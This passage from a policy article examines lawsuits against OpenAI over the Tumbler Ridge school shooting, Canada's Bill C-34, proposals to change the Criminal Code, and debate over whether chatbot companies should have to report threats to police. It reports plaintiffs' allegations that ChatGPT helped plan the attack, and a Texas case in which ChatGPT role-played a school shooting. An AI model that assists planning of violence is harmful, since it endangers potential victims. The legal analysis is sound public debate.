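By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting and had asked the court to dismiss all of them, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). OpenAI argued that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as it protects books, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a therapist who hears a patient threaten someone, since some users treat ChatGPT as a therapist. OpenAI replies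 that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

That reply is probably right about the California rule that began with the Tarasoff case, but it doesn't answer the other arguments. A therapist didn't build the patient's weapon or advise on its use. If ChatGPT helped plan the attack, as the plaintiffs allege, OpenAI looks more like the man who set the mattress on fire, because its product added to the danger. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a call in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later.

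OpenAI has also tried to keep the evidence private. It is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In December a US judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs with limited redactions, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports. This gives developers a reason to store fewer conversations, since those they store may become public.

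### Bill C-34 and the Criminal Code

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, in June 2026. Under the bill, companies that run AI chatbots would have a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, self-harm or violence. But the bill doesn't specify when a company must call the police.

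British Columbia had asked for a national threshold for reporting credible threats. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, called a duty to inform the authorities "a different step" in Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids 'promising'* (2026). He said that OpenAI already had a reporting procedure and had simply made an "egregious human error". O'Leary's account is different. If the reviewers correctly applied a threshold that was too high, a law could have corrected the problem by setting a lower one.

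Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, wanted to go further by changing the Criminal Code. On 25 September she said the right changes "will change the behaviour of AI companies" by making it clear who is accountable. She gave no evidence for this prediction, and Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* notes that she was speaking as an election candidate. Four days earlier, she had said that existing criminal law has no exemption for AI.

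The federal justice minister's office agreed with that earlier statement and called the existing law "technology-neutral". Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also sees no need to change the Code. He argues in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that existing offences and the duties in C-34 would together give prosecutors what they need.

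Diab's argument fits how criminal law treats omissions. Canada's offence of criminal negligence covers people who fail to do something the law requires and so show reckless disregard for the lives of others. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had no obvious legal duty that they could have breached, but C-34 could create one. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the bill as non-criminal legislation that puts nobody in jail. That is true of the bill's own penalties, but its new duties may expose people to jail under existing offences. A prosecutor could rely on a failure to call the police only if the bill or its regulations required the call.

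OpenAI changed its behaviour a good deal without the criminal law Sharma asked for, though she may turn out to be right. A new offence might also cause needless referrals or make companies look less for problems. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina told Global News that technology companies had already cut safety staff on the principle that "if you don't know, then you can't be held responsible."

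By early December the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which expected to consider amendments in the new year. Sharma, whose party had lost the provincial election, asked the incoming Conservative government to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing for changes to the Criminal Code, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

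### Objections to a duty to call the police

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks requiring companies to report more private conversations would encourage them to watch their users more closely. Users could face police investigations over things they never meant to do. He would instead make companies publish their standards for reporting and the number of reports they make. If those standards turned out too strict, the government could develop common ones.

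Diab has similar doubts about a reporting duty. According to PYMNTS's summary of his article for a Canadian think tank, he argues that chatbots handle a huge amount of violent fiction and emotional talk, and that a company can't see enough of a user's life to tell which threats are real. A duty, he says, would produce too many reports, burden the police and make people trust chatbots less. He also points out that the police and mental health services already knew much more about Van Rootselaar than OpenAI did.

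Another case in Mint shows how hard the judgement is. A Texas teenager had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school for hours and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI decided not to report him, as it did with Van Rootselaar. As far as its employees know, the teenager hasn't hurt anyone.

Geist's objection about surveillance is weaker in her case, because OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations. A duty that covered only threats the company had already found wouldn't have required it to watch anyone else. But such a duty would give companies a reason to stop looking for threats. Requiring them to monitor everyone would fix that, but the objection would then fully apply.

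The police's existing knowledge can also be an argument for telling them more. They had background that OpenAI lacked, so they were better placed to judge whether her conversations were serious, though they might not have acted on the tip.

Over-reporting doesn't seem to be a problem yet. Two hundred referrals a quarter is a little over two a day, across several countries. A legal duty with heavy penalties could produce far more. The victims' lawyers claim that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. If that claim is true, the company was already worried about the workload.

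OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or how often its systems make mistakes. Geist's proposal would help with this gap, though transparency alone would still leave the company to set its own threshold. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry researcher at McGill University, told Global News that developers shouldn't be the judges of their own safety.

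Solomon didn't expect mandatory reporting to the police to stifle innovation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. OpenAI discussed its first Canadian office with British Columbia's government the day after the shooting.

### Products that companies kept out

Companies do sometimes withhold AI products from a place because of its laws. The table gives some of the better-documented cases.

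| Product | Where and when | Law involved | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sony's robot dog Aibo | Illinois, 2018 | consent rules for facial recognition | Sony launched it in the United States but not in Illinois |
| ChatGPT | Italy, 2023 | privacy | OpenAI blocked Italian users after an official order, and returned four weeks later with changes |
| Google's chatbot Bard | EU, 2023 | privacy | Google launched it there about two months after most other countries |
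| Meta's Llama models that process images | EU, 2024 | mainly privacy | Meta's licence excluded developers based in the EU |
| Apple Intelligence | EU, 2024 | competition | Apple delayed it on iPhones until April 2025 |
| Therapy chatbot Ash | Illinois, 2025 | ban on AI therapy | the developer blocked users in the state |

None of these laws requires anyone to report or stop a dangerous AI system, but the cases show that a company will keep a product out of one place when it loses little money by doing so. Illinois lets people sue for $1,000 or more if a company collects their facial data without consent, and Sony's robot dog, which recognises its owner's friends, could collect many faces. Sony gave up sales of the dog in Illinois, which can't have been worth much.

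It is usually easy to confirm that a company withheld a product, but harder to confirm why. The Italian case is the clearest, because OpenAI left after an order and returned once it had met most of the regulator's demands. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for its delay, but it launched while those rules were still in force and added several European languages at the same time, so part of the delay may have been due to unfinished work. Meta was lobbying to change European regulation when it complained that the regulation was unpredictable.

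The EU's duty to report serious incidents hasn't had such an obvious effect. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU and elsewhere in August 2025, five days after the duty began to apply. This was a mild test because the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone, but OpenAI evidently preferred accepting the duty to losing European customers.

Companies threaten to leave a country more often than they leave. Rieger reports that technology companies told Canada's Senate they might have to stop serving Canadians if Bill C-22, which would give the police more access to data, passed. Executives have an incentive to say this before a vote, whether or not they would leave.
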